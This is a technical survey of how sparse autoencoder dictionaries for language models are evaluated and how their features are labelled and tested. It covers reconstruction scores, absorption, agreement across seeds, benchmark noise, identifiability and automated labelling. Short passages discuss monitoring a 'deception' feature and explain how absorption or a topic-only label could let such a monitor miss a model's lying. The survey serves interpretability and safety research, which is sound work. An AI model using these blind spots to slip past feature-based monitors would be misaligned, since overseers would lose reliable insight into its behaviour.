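Nobody has a list of a language model's true features, so researchers can only check a finished dictionary indirectly. They test whether it rebuilds the model's activations, whether its features fire when they should, and whether a second training run finds the same features. A dictionary can pass some of these checks and fail others. On several standard measures, dictionaries that consist partly of random numbers score nearly as high as fully trained ones.

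### Reconstruction and the model's loss

The cheapest check is explained variance, the share of the variation in the activations that the reconstructions capture:

explained variance = 1 − E‖x − x̂‖² / E‖x − x̄‖²

Here x̄ is the average activation, and E means an average over many tokens. Guessing x̄ every time scores 0 and perfect reconstruction scores 1. The score nearly always rises with L0, so it means little unless L0 is also given.

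A second check puts the reconstructions into the running model in place of the activations and measures how much worse it predicts the next token. Researchers usually report this relative to a baseline in which they set the activations to zero:

loss recovered = (loss with zeros − loss with reconstructions) / (loss with zeros − original loss)

Suppose the original loss is 2.5. Replacing the activations with zeros raises it to 10.5, and replacing them with reconstructions raises it to 2.58. The score is 7.92/8, or 0.99, even though a rise of 0.08 means that the model gives the correct token about 8% less probability on a typical prediction. Zeros raise the loss so much that almost any reasonable reconstruction scores well, so the raw rise in loss from reconstructions is more informative.

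*Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) shows that a dictionary can score well on these measures without being usefully sparse. One of its ReLU dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B recovered 0.993 of the loss after training on 5 million activations, and 0.995 after 500 million. Yet both versions had well over a thousand active features per token, in a residual stream with 2,304 dimensions.

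### Dead, duplicate and split features

The next step is to count the dead features, which contribute nothing. These counts are hard to compare because teams use different cut-offs. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) counts a feature as dead if it hasn't fired for 20 training batches, or about 160,000 tokens, while Templeton and colleagues use a cut-off of 10 million tokens. A feature that fires once in a million tokens would normally count as dead under Gerasimov's rule but not under Templeton's.

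Duplicate features have nearly the same direction, so we can find them by computing the cosine similarity between every pair. When Gerasimov and colleagues pool several dictionaries, they treat two directions as the same feature if their cosine is at least 0.7. This is far above chance in a space with thousands of dimensions, but it allows an angle of about 45 degrees. Two features that far apart may stand for different but related concepts, so it's worth checking whether they also fire on the same tokens.

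Feature splitting is easier to handle. In one Gemma Scope dictionary, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, found one feature for tokens starting with a lowercase "l" and another for tokens starting with a capital "L". Anyone who finds both features can use them together. To detect such splits, Chanin and colleagues train a classifier on the best k features for a concept, then on the best k + 1. If the F1 score rises by more than 0.03, they count the extra feature as part of a split. (F1 combines precision, the share of firings that are correct, with recall, the share of true cases that the classifier catches.)

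Feature splitting makes it doubtful that any one dictionary contains the model's basic units. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues moved features between dictionaries to show that a dictionary can be incomplete. They also trained a second autoencoder on the directions of a first to show that the first one's features can be broken down further. Chanin and colleagues cite an example in which this method breaks an "Einstein" feature into parts that include "German", "physicist" and "starts with E".

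### Absorption

Absorption is a more serious problem, because the affected feature looks fine. Take two directions of length 1 at right angles to each other: s for "starts with S" and t for the word "short". Suppose that both are present at strength 1 on the token "short", so that the activation is s + t. A dictionary can represent it exactly in two ways:

- two features, s and t, each at strength 1, with an L1 norm of 2
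- one merged feature with direction (s + t)/√2 at strength √2, with an L1 norm of about 1.41

L1 and L0 penalties and a TopK limit all favour the merged feature. The dictionary still uses s for "snake" and "sugar", and it never has to represent t alone, because "short" always starts with S. The resulting "S" feature activates on most S words but not on "short".

Chanin and colleagues reproduced this with four synthetic features at right angles to each other in 50 dimensions. The autoencoder recovered all four perfectly when they fired independently. When the researchers changed the data so that one feature fired only if another did, the autoencoder's unit for the more general feature stopped firing whenever the specific feature was present.

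They found the same pattern in Gemma 2 2B. In one dictionary for layer 3, feature 6510 detects words that start with S, with an F1 of 0.81, but it doesn't fire on "short". Feature 1085, which fires on variants of "short", fires instead. Its direction is only about a fifth as similar to the "starts with S" direction as feature 6510's is, but it fires about five times as strongly, so it adds a similar amount of that direction. Ablating feature 1085 greatly reduced the model's preference for "S" when asked for the word's first letter. After they removed the "starts with S" part from the feature's direction, ablating the feature had no significant effect.

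To measure absorption across a whole dictionary, they looked for tokens that a linear probe classifies correctly but on which none of the concept's main features fire. A token counts as absorption if a single other feature has by far the largest effect on the answer and points at least slightly along the probe's direction. They found absorption in every dictionary they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and more of it in wide dictionaries with a low L0. The method probably undercounts, because it misses general features that fire weakly and cases where the effect is split among several specific features. It also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B, where attention has moved the spelling information to another token.

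An inactive feature is therefore weak evidence that a concept is absent. Someone who monitors a "deception" feature to forecast a model's behaviour could miss the kinds of deception that are common enough to have their own features.

### Agreement between random seeds

An autoencoder starts from random weights set by a *random seed*. If a dictionary describes the model and not just one training run, training with a different seed should give the same features in a different order.

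Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained dictionaries from different random seeds on the same data in the same order. They paired the features of two dictionaries one to one to maximise total similarity, once using the detectors and once using the directions. They counted a feature as shared if both pairings matched it to the same feature and both cosines were at least 0.7. Two dictionaries of 32,768 features for an MLP layer of Pythia 160M, a small open model, shared 42% of their features. Two dictionaries of 131,072 features for Llama 3 8B shared 30%. With nine seeds for Pythia, about 35% of the features in a typical dictionary appeared in none of the other eight.

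Many of the features found in only one dictionary were interpretable. One responded to abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations, and its description predicted well when it fired, but the closest feature in the other dictionary responded to something different. A single run therefore misses some interpretable features. Longer training increased the overlap between dictionaries, while using larger dictionaries or allowing more features to be active at once reduced it.

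Gerasimov and colleagues looked at individual features. They trained 96 TopK dictionaries of 16,384 features for layer 7 of GPT-2 and recorded how often each feature of one dictionary reappeared in the others. The average was about 75%, which is much higher than 42%, but they compared only directions and used a different model, site and dictionary size. Most features reappeared either nearly always or hardly ever. The type of autoencoder made a large difference:

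| Type | Active features | Variance explained | Features in at least 95% of runs | Features in at most 5% of runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |

More training reduced the unstable share, but only to about 8% at 10 billion tokens.

The unstable features fired less often than the stable ones, and more of them seemed to track fragments of words or punctuation. The team removed four times as many unstable features as stable ones to make up for their lower firing rate, but removing them still barely changed the reconstruction or the model's loss. This suggests that the unstable features matter little on typical text. It is weaker evidence about rare behaviour, because a feature that matters in one prompt out of a million has almost no effect on an average.

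Agreement between seeds can't prove that a feature is correct either. Whatever causes one run to merge "short" with "starts with S" is present in every run, so they might all learn the same wrong feature.

### Known features in synthetic data

Synthetic data lets researchers compare learned features with the true ones. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) generated 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions and built activations from about 20 of them at a time. They gave each autoencoder the correct dictionary size and L0.

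When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. BatchTopK explained about 67% of the variance but recovered only 3 of 3,200 features, where a match meant a cosine similarity above 0.8. JumpReLU and Matryoshka did about as badly. TopK's success on the same data shows that the data contained enough information to recover the features, so the other three types must have converged to a different solution.

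Korznikov and colleagues then made some features far more common than others, as they are in real text. All four types now explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other three recovered only 7% to 9%, nearly all of them among the most common. These percentages depend on the set-up. Real concepts aren't random directions that fire independently, and 71% is low compared with the dictionaries for GPT-2 above. But the test shows that a dictionary can explain most of the variance and still miss most of the true features.

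### Random dictionaries and random transformers

For real activations, Korznikov and colleagues compared trained dictionaries with versions that could learn only in part. One version kept its directions fixed at random values and another kept its detectors fixed. A third, "soft-frozen", could adjust its directions but had to keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with their random starting values. The headline results were close:

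| Score | Partly random | Fully trained |
|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Sparse probing | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Causal editing | 0.73 | 0.72 |

These scores therefore can't show that a dictionary has found the model's own features. However, a "soft-frozen" dictionary can still learn a great deal. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its random starting point can have a cosine of up to 0.6 with any direction at right angles to that starting point, which is far above chance. The versions with fully fixed directions or detectors are a stricter control.

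As a different control, Gerasimov and colleagues trained dictionaries on a GPT-2 with random weights, which has learned nothing about language. Automated descriptions of the features could still score well, presumably because the activations still depend on which token is present. However, agreement between dictionaries trained with different seeds collapsed, whereas a large share of the features for the trained GPT-2 remained stable across seeds. Of the checks so far that work on real models, this one most clearly distinguishes a model that has learned structure from one that hasn't.

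### SAEBench and its noise

Most teams compare dictionaries with *SAEBench* (2025), a standard set of tests. Besides reconstruction and absorption, it measures how well a few features can classify a known concept (sparse probing) and how well a language model can describe a feature. It also includes several tests of whether changing features has only the intended effect. In *SAEBench*, Matryoshka dictionaries separated concepts much better than other types despite slightly worse reconstruction, which supports using measures other than reconstruction.

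In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) audited six of the tests, and two did badly. Targeted Probe Perturbation ablates the features for one class and checks that classifiers for other classes still work. Spurious Correlation Removal ablates features for an irrelevant attribute, such as gender in a classifier of professions, to see whether the classifier stops relying on it. With 500 features ablated, scores on both tests fell as the dictionaries were trained for longer, which would imply that an untrained dictionary is better. One version of Targeted Probe Perturbation gave an average score of 0.094 on a single dictionary, but two runs had to differ by 0.083 for the difference to be meaningful.

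The most reliable test was a version of sparse probing that uses 113 datasets instead of 5. But when Chanin trained four slightly different Matryoshka dictionaries with three seeds each, only 7 of 34 measures distinguished the variants, and 4 of those measured reconstruction. Small gains on SAEBench are therefore a poor reason to choose one dictionary over another.

### When the true dictionary can be recovered

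The failures above leave open whether the activations contain enough information to determine the true features, which is the problem of *identifiability*. Suppose that every activation is a sum x = Dz with at most k active features, and that we know D. If two different codes u and v gave the same x, then D(u − v) would be zero, and u − v would have at most 2k non-zero entries. So the code is unique as long as every set of 2k directions is linearly independent, meaning that no direction in the set is a weighted sum of the others.

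The five directions in the pentagon meet this condition only for k = 1. Any two of them are independent, but four directions in a plane never are. Adding directions 1 and 3, for example, gives exactly 0.62 times direction 2, so no method could tell those two features at strength 1 from feature 2 at strength 0.62. In practice there is also noise, so the directions need a margin. The usual condition is

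‖Dv‖ ≥ γ‖v‖

for some fixed γ above zero and every v with at most 2k non-zero entries. An error in x then causes an error in the code at most 1/γ times as large. Low overlap between the directions helps to satisfy this condition.

Finding an unknown D also requires varied data. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) proves that if every combination of k features occurs at sufficiently varied strengths, no other dictionary of the same size and sparsity fits the data exactly, and none fits with fewer active features. A smaller dictionary would have to use at least 2k features on some input. *Towards Atoms of Large Language Models* (2025) gives related conditions, including some under which minimising the L1 norm finds the exact code.

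Language models probably break several of these assumptions. Many combinations of features never occur, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that reconstruction alone can't separate two features that always appear together. Nobody knows the true k, which may vary from token to token. Even if the data determines the correct features, training may not find them, as BatchTopK's recovery of 3 out of 3,200 suggests. Ghosh and colleagues prove that dictionaries trained on smaller and larger samples converge to the same features as the samples grow, but they have to assume identifiability and successful training, neither of which more data can provide.

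### Concepts that need several directions

The theory also assumes that each concept has one direction. Hindupur and colleagues mention refusal and role-playing as behaviour that seems to involve several directions, along with the days of the week, which form a ring. If a concept fills a plane, any two different axes in that plane describe it equally well, so different training runs can learn different axes.

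Gerasimov and colleagues tested whether this could explain unstable features. In synthetic data with 32 dimensions, they placed 80 features in general positions and 20 in a shared plane. The 80 reappeared in nearly every run, but the 20 reappeared in only about a quarter of runs. Similarly, real unstable features didn't reappear individually, but the region they occupied in one run closely matched the region they occupied in another. Someone comparing two dictionaries should therefore compare groups of features as well as individual ones. The similarity between the real and synthetic results doesn't prove that all instability has this cause.

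Some of what the dictionary misses may have structure too. Chanin and colleagues cite work by Joshua Engels and colleagues, who found that a linear method can't fully break down the reconstruction error. A forecaster who uses only the features discards this error, including anything in it that affects the model's behaviour. Chanin and colleagues added the error back in their ablation tests. This keeps the model's output unchanged until the researcher alters a feature, but what the error contains remains unexplained.

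### The case for atomic features

Peng and colleagues are more optimistic. They propose that models build their representations from a fixed set of "atomic" features, and that larger dictionaries recover more of them, starting with the most common. They prove a version of this for dictionaries too small to hold every atomic feature. If the features' frequency falls as 1/rank², the number that a dictionary of size m is guaranteed to recover grows at least in proportion to √m. Making the dictionary 32 times larger would then multiply the guaranteed number by only about 6. In simulations, dictionaries recovered many more features than the proof guarantees.

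One test of the theory used two text-embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector, and dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features. About 70% of the directions in the 4,096-feature dictionaries had a match (a cosine of at least 0.7) in all five larger dictionaries. Dictionaries trained on different datasets shared between 26% and 59% of their directions, compared with a median of 1% for principal component analysis, a standard method that finds the directions with the most variance.

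The theory also predicts that general features lost to splitting or absorption should return in large enough dictionaries. The table shows the share of words with each beginning on which the best "starts with a" feature fired:

| Dictionary size | "ah" | "ab" | "ap" | "as" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 100% | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 100% | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 100% | 95% | 93% | 98% |

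In the middle dictionary, separate features for "ab", "ap" and "as" have each absorbed part of the general direction. The largest dictionary has both the general feature and the specific ones.

This seems to contradict Chanin and colleagues, who found more absorption in wider dictionaries and doubted that changing size or sparsity would be enough to fix it. The results differ partly because Peng and colleagues allowed 32 active features in the small dictionaries and 128 in the largest. The dip disappeared when they allowed more active features in the small dictionaries, so its main cause may have been too low an L0.

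The two teams also make different assumptions about strength. Suppose "starts with S" is present at strength p and "short" at strength c. The activation can be rewritten as

p·s + c·t = (p − c)·s + c·(s + t)

In Chanin and colleagues' synthetic data, the general feature's strength p always equals the specific feature's strength c, so the general feature drops out completely and absorption doesn't worsen the reconstruction. Peng and colleagues assume that the specific feature is sometimes stronger than the general one. When it is, p − c is negative, which a feature activation can't be, so the merged feature gives a worse reconstruction. Researchers could measure how often this happens in a language model.

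### A measure of monosemanticity

None of these results shows whether features are more monosemantic than the units they replace. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation* (Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues, EACL 2026) compares the two directly, using text with known labels such as parts of speech or news topics. The researchers first listed the 80 most active units for each label. For parts of speech, about 38% of the units listed from Gemma 2 2B were on every label's list, compared with about 18% of those listed from a dictionary of 16,000 features.

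A unit that fires for two labels may still fire at clearly different strengths. Their main score therefore compares the full distribution of a unit's activations under each label, using a standard measure called the Jensen–Shannon distance. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap at all. Fereidouni and colleagues average it over all units:

| | Parts of speech | News topics | Emotions | DBpedia categories | Named entities |
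|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.343 | 0.366 | 0.322 | 0.405 | 0.308 |
| 16,000 features | 0.539 | 0.650 | 0.431 | 0.621 | 0.581 |
| 65,000 features | 0.600 | 0.709 | 0.446 | 0.680 | 0.621 |

The dictionaries score best on all five datasets, and the larger one does better each time. But the score measures how well a unit separates labels, which isn't quite the same as whether it responds to one concept. A unit that always fired at strength 1 for nouns, 2 for verbs and 3 for adjectives would get a perfect score of 1. Any unit whose activations all fall under a single label also scores 1, which is more likely for units that rarely fire, so some of the gain may come from sparsity alone. Running the same test on a dictionary with fixed random directions would show how much of it does.

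The comparison also uses a fairly weak baseline. Its "neurons" are single coordinates of a layer's hidden state, which normally means the residual stream, where the axes have no special role. Like any method based on labels, the comparison can only test concepts that somebody has already listed, as *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence* (2026) notes.

### What would reconcile the results

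Two studies found similar proportions of shared features but drew opposite conclusions about whether a universal set exists. Paulo and Belrose found that 30% to 42% of features were shared between seeds. They compared this with the perfect agreement that a unique set would imply, and took it as evidence against a universal set. Peng and colleagues found that 26% to 59% were shared between datasets. They compared this with the 1% from principal component analysis, and took it as evidence for a universal set.

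The 70% figure also covers only about 3,000 persistent directions, roughly 2% of the 131,072 in the largest dictionary. How often a feature fires may explain why these directions persist and many others don't. Peng and colleagues found that common features were more likely to persist, and Gerasimov and colleagues found that stable features fired more often. But Paulo and Belrose found a significant number of frequent features that did not appear with any other seed.

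The amount of training also affects how many features two dictionaries share. Ghosh and colleagues compared dictionaries trained on less data with one trained on 500 million activations, using Paulo and Belrose's strict matching rule. For BatchTopK on Gemma 2 2B, the shared portion rose from 2% at 5 million activations to 17% at 25 million and 29% at 50 million, and was still rising. In two of their three example pairs, the matching features have the same index in both dictionaries, so the runs probably started from the same random weights. If so, independent runs might agree even less.

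A direct test would be to train dictionaries of many sizes on the residual stream of one language model, using several seeds per size, enough data for the overlap to level off, and an L0 that rises with size, and then to compare features that fire equally often. If the atomic theory is right, features of a given frequency should agree more between seeds as dictionaries grow, even if average agreement falls because large dictionaries contain more rare features. If agreement falls at every frequency, the theory is probably wrong for language models, at least for single directions. Peng and colleagues name residual streams as the natural next step.

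Until then, a forecaster can train several dictionaries and prefer the features that recur. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the features from several seeds, kept the ones most likely to reappear, and used them as the starting point for a short training run. The resulting dictionary explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary one. This method requires several training runs instead of one, and the features it is most likely to lose are rare ones, which may matter most for rare behaviour.

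## Naming features and testing the names

A finished dictionary lists features as numbered directions, without descriptions. Each feature needs a description, or *label*, before anyone can use it to reason about behaviour. For example, researchers had to look at the texts on which feature 1085 fires before they could describe it as firing on variants of "short". Dictionaries have too many features for people to label by hand, so language models now write and test most labels, a practice called *automated interpretability*.

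### Writing a label

In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) set out a procedure that many later teams have followed. They ran language models on 10 million tokens of text and recorded where each feature fired. For each feature, they gave Llama 3.1 70B 40 passages of 32 tokens, with the firing tokens marked and their activation strengths listed, and asked for a short description of the pattern. They put the cost at $200 per million features. They expected such short passages to work poorly for features that stay active over long stretches of text.

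The label depends on which passages the model gets. When Paulo and colleagues used only the strongest examples, the labels were concise and specific but missed many of the weaker activations. Examples from the whole range of activations gave labels that covered more cases, though some were too broad to be useful. Using only the strongest examples can also hide polysemanticity. Bricken and colleagues noted that many neurons seem to respond to one concept until someone looks at their weaker activations.

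*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* combines up to ten of the strongest examples with five from each quarter of the activation range. The test passages come from different articles, and one language model writes the labels while another tests them.

### Three ways to score a label

*Simulation* tests a label by having a language model use it to predict how strongly the feature fires on each token of a text. The score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations, so 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. Steven Bills and colleagues at OpenAI introduced the method for neurons in 2023.

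In *detection*, the judge gets the label and a set of passages, and decides for each passage whether the feature fires anywhere in it. With equal numbers of firing and non-firing passages, guessing gives 50% accuracy. The judge doesn't have to find the right token, so a label that describes only the topic can score well.

*Fuzzing* tests a label against individual tokens. The judge gets passages in which some tokens are marked and decides whether the marked tokens fit the label. Random guessing gives 50% here too. A label that names the right word but not the context it has to appear in can score well on fuzzing and worse on detection. A higher score on detection than on fuzzing suggests that the label describes the context but not the specific tokens.

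Paulo and colleagues estimated that scoring 100,000 features with Llama 70B would cost about $590 for detection, $680 for fuzzing and at least $3,600 for simulation. They also had people rate 81 labels. Fuzzing scores had the highest rank correlation with the human ratings, at 0.69, compared with 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection.

### Labels that are too narrow or too broad

Suppose a feature fires on apologies of all kinds, but most strongly on the word "sorry", and a model that has seen only the strongest examples labels it "the word 'sorry'". A detection test with 100 firing and 100 non-firing passages might give:

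| | Feature fires | Feature doesn't fire |
|---|---|---|
| Judge predicts firing | 38 | 2 |
| Judge predicts no firing | 62 | 98 |

The label has a precision of 95%, because 38 of the 40 predicted firings are real. Its recall is only 38%, because the judge misses 62 of the 100 real ones. A test on only the strongest examples would hide the low recall, since nearly all of them contain "sorry".

The precision is also misleading, because the feature fires on half of the test passages. In ordinary text, it may fire on fewer than one passage in 10,000. At that rate, wrongly predicting a firing in 2% of the other passages produces about 200 false alarms for each passage where the feature really fires, and precision drops below 1%.

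A label can also be too broad. "Polite phrases" covers all the apologies, but also "thank you" and "please". Random passages where the feature does not fire may not reveal this, because few of them contain polite phrases. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* therefore adds harder cases, in which the feature does not fire but another feature with a similar direction does.

Broad labels also make it hard to tell features apart. McCann (2026), in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, found that many features share a label, and that the average label provides only 70% of the information needed to identify its feature. In a dictionary of 16,384 features, that would be like narrowing the choice to about 18. McCann also proved that detection-style scores don't change when features share a label, so a group of features can have the same label and all score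 well.

### How far to trust the scores

Even a high score may be weak evidence that a label is accurate. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, examined stored tests from Neuronpedia, a public website with a page for each feature of many dictionaries. In fuzzing tests for 500 features of GPT-2 small, the non-firing passages had 3.6 marked tokens on average and the firing ones had 1.9. A rule that used only the number of marks, not the label, was right 96.9% of the time, compared with 83.8% for the language models used as judges. Simulation has a similar weakness. In 91% of the stored passages, the token on which the feature fires most strongly is exactly in the middle, and always guessing the middle token gives a correlation of 0.73.

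The judges may not have used these clues. When Chen removed the clue from the marks, a Llama judge's scores stayed about the same. But a score that is possible without the label isn't evidence that the label is good. Chen recommends reporting the judge's score alongside the best score achievable without the label, and repeating the test with shuffled labels. On passages without the clues, one judge's predictions correlated at 0.33 with the real activations when it was given the right label and 0.01 when it was given a shuffled one.

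Scores also depend on choices unrelated to the feature. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) varied the text collection, the random draw of examples, the model that wrote the labels and the wording of the labels. Together these choices affected scores more than the type of autoencoder did. They measured reliability as the share of the variation in scores that comes from stable differences between features. When they only reworded the labels, reliability was 0.82 and 0.93 for detection in the two language models they tested, but 0.24 and 0.27 for fuzzing. With a new random draw of examples, reliability did not exceed 0.35 for any scoring method, and the ten best features by detection or simulation overlapped with the previous ten about as much as expected by chance.

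This makes fuzzing a poor choice as the only test, despite its agreement with human ratings. The judge's reading ability seems less of a problem. In *C²R* (2026), GPT-5-mini and people agreed 97.3% of the time on whether a feature would fire. For someone who relies on a handful of features, it makes sense to test each label on many passages and read some of them personally.

A person who does this can also find out why a label fails. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *DECODE*, built a tool for this and tried it with three experts on 16,384 features of Gemma 2 9B. The tool compares labels from three language models, along with three scores for each label, and trains a classifier to extend the experts' judgements to the remaining features. The experts sort failures into four types. Rewriting the label can fix two of them, in which it leaves out a spelling pattern or a shared context. The other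 two are faults in the dictionary that a better label won't fix, in which a feature fires on unrelated texts or two features divide one concept arbitrarily.

### Labels for what a feature does

All the labels so far describe the texts on which a feature fires, so they can miss its effect on the model's output. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a feature that fires mainly on text about business and financial competition but promotes words about war. Together, the two descriptions suggest that the feature helps produce phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war".

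Their cheaper method for finding such effects, VocabProj, multiplies the feature's direction d by W, the final matrix that produces the logits:

token scores = W · LayerNorm(d)

The model applies LayerNorm, a rescaling step, before this matrix. A language model then writes a label from the 50 highest- and 50 lowest-scoring tokens. The other method, TokenChange, sets the feature to a high value on 32 random prompts and lists the tokens whose logits change most.

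Labels based on inputs were usually better at describing when a feature fires, while labels based on outputs were usually better at describing its effects. In a steering test on Gemma 2 2B, a judge was given a feature's label and three sets of generated text, and had to pick the set produced by strengthening that feature. Guessing would be right 33% of the time. The judge was right 49% of the time with input-based labels, and 57% and 55% with labels from two output-based methods, VocabProj and TokenChange. Labels that combined both kinds of evidence did best on tests of both when a feature fires and what effects it has.

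Some features are much easier to describe by their outputs than by their inputs. Paulo and colleagues found one in Gemma 2 9B that promotes words about reputation but has no simple pattern in its inputs. Its input-based label scored only 0.6 on detection, so a researcher filtering out low-scoring features might have discarded it.

### From human ratings to agents that run experiments

In 2023, Bricken and colleagues began by comparing features with neurons by hand. One member of the team rated 162 features and neurons from their one-layer model without knowing which were which. The rater scored 412 ranges of activation strength separately, and a score above 8 meant fairly interpretable. The median was 12 for features and 0 for neurons. Weaker activations fitted the labels less well than strong ones.

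To cover more features, the team had Anthropic's model Claude write labels and predict activations on new text from those labels. Its predictions were significantly better for features than for neurons. Claude also used the labels to judge whether a feature or neuron promoted a particular token, and was right 74% of the time for features and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% for guessing. These results come from a very small model, in which a feature's effect on the output is unusually direct.

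These methods test a label after it has been written, whereas *SAGE* (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tests labels as part of writing them. GPT-5 proposed several labels from a feature's ten strongest examples, wrote a new text to test each one, and measured the feature's activation on that text. It then accepted, rejected or refined the label, or tried a different text. A feature can keep several labels if it responds to several things.

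For one feature in Qwen3 4B, Neuronpedia's label was negative contractions with "n't". The feature stayed silent on "won't" and "don't", and SAGE narrowed the label to "can't". Han and colleagues compared the two sources of labels in four layers of each of three models. These are averages over the layers:

| | Texts that activate the feature: Neuronpedia | Texts that activate the feature: SAGE | Correlation with real activations: Neuronpedia | Correlation with real activations: SAGE |
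|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.31 | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.73 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.17 | 0.40 | 0.66 | 0.68 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.42 | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.74 |

The first two columns give the share of texts written from the label that brought the feature to at least half its highest known activation. SAGE roughly doubles this share, but it also builds its labels by writing texts and checking whether they activate the feature, so this measure is biased in its favour. The correlations, which use existing text, improve much less. The study covers only ten features per layer. Running several rounds of GPT-5 for each feature also costs far more than asking for a label once.

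### Labels from the model's weights

Two methods from 2026 can name a new feature without example texts. *SAEVerbalizer* (Meng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) adds the feature's direction to the activations of a Gemma 3 model as it processes a fixed prompt, and fine-tunes the later layers to write the label. The training data included up to 48,000 features with Neuronpedia labels that had passed a quality filter.

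The best version of the model, with 27 billion parameters, agreed with Neuronpedia's label for 52.3% of unseen features in a broad sample and 56.1% in a sample with stricter quality requirements. Agreement rose to 80.5% for features near the start of the dictionary, where the most general features tend to be in this kind of dictionary. Without fine-tuning, agreement was below 3%. The trained model also worked on another dictionary for the same layer. But the Neuronpedia labels came from the strongest examples, so a label that matches them isn't necessarily correct. The model can also disagree with Neuronpedia without being wrong. For a feature that Neuronpedia describes as "lasting, enduring, eternal states", the model wrote "forever", which was the strongest token in every example.

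In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) find which tokens activate each feature by comparing its detector with the model's starting vectors for tokens. They compute the tokens it promotes in the same way as VocabProj, and they don't use a language model to write labels. They count a feature as "semantic" if its top tokens are similar in spelling and meaning and stand out clearly from the rest.

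By this standard, about 24% of the features in Gemma 2 2B and 26% in Gemma 2 9B promote a coherent group of tokens. These shares depend on cut-offs that Liu and Deng chose by inspection. In Llama 3.1 8B, almost no features in the early layers pass the output test, compared with over half in the last layer. To check the method, they ablated semantic features and measured the change in the logit of each feature's top token. In 88% to 100% of pairs, this change was larger than when they ablated a comparable non-semantic feature.

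Features that fail this test may still matter, because some affect where attention moves information. An attention layer computes a *query* and a *key* for each token, and the better one token's query matches an earlier token's key, the more information moves from the earlier token to the later one. Liu and Deng used the weights to find features that strongly affect these matches. In each test, ablating the ones that act on queries changed the attention they were meant to control at least 43 times as much, at the median, as ablating comparable features. A list of texts or promoted tokens wouldn't reveal this role.

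### From the label to the forecast

Forecasting behaviour from features requires predicting which features will fire on a prompt and how they will affect the output. An error in a feature's label can spoil either prediction. For example, a forecaster relying on Neuronpedia's "n't" label would wrongly expect the Qwen3 feature to fire on "won't". If predictions based on the label are right 80% of the time for firing and 80% of the time for effect, and the errors are independent, both are right only 64% of the time.

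Someone who has the prompt can run the model and read the feature activations, which avoids the first kind of error, but they still need the label to know how the activations affect the output. A feature labelled "deception" because it fires on stories about liars may only indicate that the text is about lying, and have no effect on whether the model itself lies. Simulation, detection and fuzzing only test when a feature fires, so they can't distinguish a feature that affects whether the model lies from one that only indicates the topic.

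## Measuring what a feature does to the output

To find out whether a "deception" feature affects what a model writes or only indicates the topic, researchers have to measure its effect on the output. The methods range from one that needs little more than the model's weights to one that can take tens of thousands of generated texts. Those that need less compute leave out more of the model's processing, so they are most useful for narrowing down the candidate features.

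### Direct effect on the logits

The residual stream is a running sum, so whatever a feature contributes at one layer is still in the sum at the end, unless a later layer cancels it. If we ignore the later layers, a feature with activation a and direction d changes the logit of a token t by

direct effect on t = a × (Wₜ · d)

where Wₜ is the row of the final matrix that computes t's logit. The dot product is the same on every prompt, so we only have to calculate it once.

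Suppose a feature has an activation of 4, and its direction adds 0.5 per unit of activation to the logit of "bridge". The feature then adds 4 × 0.5 = 2 to that logit. This multiplies the odds of "bridge" relative to a token the feature doesn't affect by e², or about 7.4. If these were the only two tokens and they were equally likely before, the probability of "bridge" rises from 50% to about 88%. Adding 2 to every token's logit wouldn't change any probabilities, because they depend only on the differences between logits.

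The real effect will differ from 2, partly because of normalisation. Before applying the final matrix, the model divides the residual stream by roughly its own length, which depends on the feature and everything else in the stream. If "bridge" and the other token would both have a logit of 6 without the feature, and the feature makes the stream 5% longer, their logits become 8/1.05 = 7.62 and 6/1.05 = 5.71. The gap is 1.90 instead of 2, and the odds go up by a factor of 6.7. VocabProj normalises the feature's direction without the rest of the stream, so it can rank the tokens that a feature promotes but can't give the size of the effect on a particular prompt.

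Later layers are a bigger problem because they also read the feature and can amplify its effect, cancel it or turn it into something else. The approximation is therefore best near the end of the model. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) measured this on 100 random features from each layer of two Gemma 2 models. They listed the 20 tokens with the highest direct effect for each feature. A feature's *input score* is the share of its most strongly activating tokens that are on this list. Its *output score* measures how likely the top-ranked token from the list becomes when they greatly strengthen the feature on the neutral prompt "In my experience,".

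In the first half of the models, features tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero. In the last third, the reverse was true. An early-layer feature's list of promoted tokens therefore mostly describes what the feature responds to. For example, one feature in layer 8 fires on "primary" and has "primary" at the top of its list, but strengthening it didn't make Gemma write "primary". At high strength, the model wrote "school" over and over, as if "primary" had been the previous word.

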